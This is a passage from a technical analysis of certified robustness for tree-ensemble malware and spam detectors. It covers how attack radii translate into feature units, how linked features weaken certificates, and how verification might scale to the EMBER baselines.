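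On both security datasets, the verified accuracy of large-spread forests hardly depends on which norm is used to measure the attacker's changes. On REWEMA with 101 trees, it is the same in L1, L2 and L-infinity at each budget, whereas on the image datasets an L1 attacker with the same budget is usually weaker. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the features each model relies on. On REWEMA, ordinary forests rely on a few numerical features, while large-spread forests rely more on categorical and ordinal ones, whose values are far apart. On web spam, ordinary forests give weight to some features with values bunched near zero, while large-spread forests give more weight to features with scattered values.

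An attacker with a budget of 0.015 cannot change a categorical feature whose values are widely spaced. Some of the robustness on REWEMA therefore comes from the choice of distance. The certificate does not cover edits that switch such a feature, so if a malware author can make one easily, the model's greater reliance on the feature becomes a weakness.

### Radii for counts, hashed names and histograms

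A normalised radius applies the same number to features with very different meanings, so one has to convert a radius of 0.015 back into each feature's units to see what it permits.

For a count, the conversion depends on the largest value in the data. If the file with the most imports has 2,000, then 0.015 corresponds to 30 imports, and the ordinary web-spam model's average r* of 0.00076 would correspond to one or two. If a single unusual file has 20,000 imports, then 0.015 corresponds to 300. But that outlier also brings the scaled values of ordinary files closer together. Files with 40 and 100 imports are then only 0.003 apart, so a threshold between them gives both a very small r*.

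The average r* of ordinary boosted trees is about 75 times larger on handwritten 2s and 6s than on web spam. Part of this gap may only reflect scaling, because pixels use their whole range while some important web-spam features have values concentrated near zero. This is one reason to be careful when comparing r* across datasets.

Small counts have the opposite problem, because changing the count by one can exceed the radius. A chain of redirects can touch at most seven continents. When this count is rescaled from 0–7 to 0–1, adding or removing one continent moves the feature by about 0.14. The greedy training algorithm of Chen and colleagues places thresholds midway between neighbouring values, or about 0.07 from each. M2 lets the feature fall by 0.03, which never crosses a threshold, so training treats the number of continents as impossible to lower. M2 also lets the feature rise by 0.12,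 which does cross a threshold, so training defends against an added continent even though no spammer could add one within that limit.

The MILP has a related bias. It treats every feature as continuous, so it measures the distance to the nearest threshold, but a spammer has to change a discrete feature by a whole step. For such features, the computed evasion distance can be half the true distance.

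In EMBER's import features, adding one function typically changes one of the 1,024 hashed bins by one unit. If the largest value in that bin is 4, the change is 0.25 after scaling, so an L-infinity radius of 0.015 excludes even the smallest possible edit to the bin. L0 distance is more informative for these features because adding ten functions changes at most ten bins.

Hashing also makes a bin's value easy to raise, because an attacker can import any harmless function whose name hashes to that bin. A cost model for hashed features should therefore base the difficulty of raising a bin's value on the easiest function to add, and the difficulty of lowering it on whether the malware can work without the functions it already imports in that bin.

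The byte histogram records shares, so the effect of an edit depends on the length of the file. Suppose an attacker appends bytes until they make up a share λ of the new file. If the original share of some byte value was s and its share in the added content is q, then the histogram entry changes by

λ × (q − s).

If an attacker pads a file with a single byte value, q = 1 for that value. When s is close to 0.004, the average share among 256 values, a radius of 0.015 on the raw shares covers padding of about 1.5% of the original length. If the attacker instead appends ordinary-looking content, in which no share differs from the original by more than 0.05, the same radius covers padding up to λ = 0.3, or 43% of the original length. Appending content with the same byte distribution as the file doesn't change the histogram, however long the content is.

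Scaling can shrink these amounts considerably. If the largest share of a given byte value in any training file is 5%, dividing by that maximum multiplies all distances on that entry by 20. A radius of 0.015 then allows a change of only 0.00075 in the raw share, or about 750 added bytes in a file of one million.

### Features that cannot move independently

A box lets each feature take any value in its interval independently of the others, but real features are linked. For example, the 256 shares in a byte histogram always sum to 1, so an increase in one requires a decrease elsewhere. A box with a budget of 0.01 still includes vectors in which all 256 shares rise by 0.01, bringing their sum to 3.56.

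A certificate is weaker when the box includes feature vectors that no file can produce. Suppose a detector uses the shares of zero bytes, printable characters and all other bytes, which are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in some malicious file. Each of three trees lowers the score if a different share rises by more than 0.04, and the verdict flips only if all three shares do. With a budget of 0.05, the box includes this combination, so an exact verifier reports an evasion. But the shares always sum to 1, so they can't all rise together. No edit to the file can flip the verdict, yet the verifier can't certify the file for any budget above 0.04.

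Many of the Twitter features limit one another's values. A chain cannot touch more continents than countries, or have more top-level domains (endings such as .com) than domains. The shortest chain in a network cannot be longer than any other chain. The lowest-cost evasion that the MILP finds may break these rules, in which case a real spammer would have to pay more. The exact costs in the study are therefore lower bounds on the cost of a real evasion, as long as the prices are right.

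Rules about order, such as continents and countries, fit into the 2016 MILP as constraints on its threshold tests. A fixed sum needs slightly more work, because the program records which thresholds a feature has passed but not its value. The solver would need one continuous variable for the change in each histogram entry, tied to its tests, and the constraint

δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_256 = 0.

This makes the problem larger and removes the box shape that the faster methods depend on. The multi-level bound remains valid if the sum is left out, but it is just as pessimistic as before.

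Ignoring links between features never makes a certificate false, but the certificate covers an edit only if every feature the edit changes stays within its interval. If padding pushes the file's length outside its interval, the edit is not covered, even if every histogram entry stays within bounds.

### Certified models next to the EMBER baselines

REWEMA is a small stand-in for modern malware data, with about 1% as many samples as EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files. The models are closer in size than the datasets. The table gives the maximum number of leaves each model's settings allow.

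| Model | Features | Trees | Leaves at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web spam, boosted trees | 254 | 100 | 25,600 |
| REWEMA, large forest | 630 | 101 | 6,464 |
| Twitter spam, robust models | 25 | 150 | Limited mainly by the training data |
| EMBER baseline, 2018 | 2,351 | 100 | 3,100 |
| EMBER2024 baseline | 2,568 | 500 | 32,000 |

The 2018 baseline has no more trees or leaves than the web-spam model, which the MILP verified exactly in under a minute per sample. The EMBER2024 baseline has five times as many trees, but its leaf count is only a quarter higher than the web-spam model's limit. The clear difference is that both baselines use four to ten times as many features as REWEMA and web spam.

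More features do not always mean slower verification. The MILP took 23 seconds per image for 1,000 trees on 784 pixels, but more than an hour per sample for 300 trees on the 28 features of HIGGS. Only a trial would show how long a malware model takes to verify. If each of EMBER's 100,000 malicious test files took as long as a web-spam sample, exact verification would take about 55 days on one machine, and the multi-level bound would take about 11 hours.

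Large-spread training would face its own obstacle on EMBER, where many features are flags or hashed bins with few distinct values. In Calzavara and colleagues' LightGBM version, trees can share a feature only if it has several useful thresholds. By count alone, a model as large as the EMBER2024 baseline would fit, since it has up to 31,500 tests, or about 12 per feature, and the limit at a budget of 0.015 is 34 trees per feature.

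Cost-aware training would need ratings for more than 2,500 features in two directions. Chen and colleagues suggest rating groups of features with similar meanings, or keeping a uniform budget for most features and setting separate costs for a few. EMBER's feature groups suit the first option, since one rating could cover all 1,024 function bins. That rating would have to be generous, because a box that lets each bin rise by one unit lets all 1,024 rise at once.
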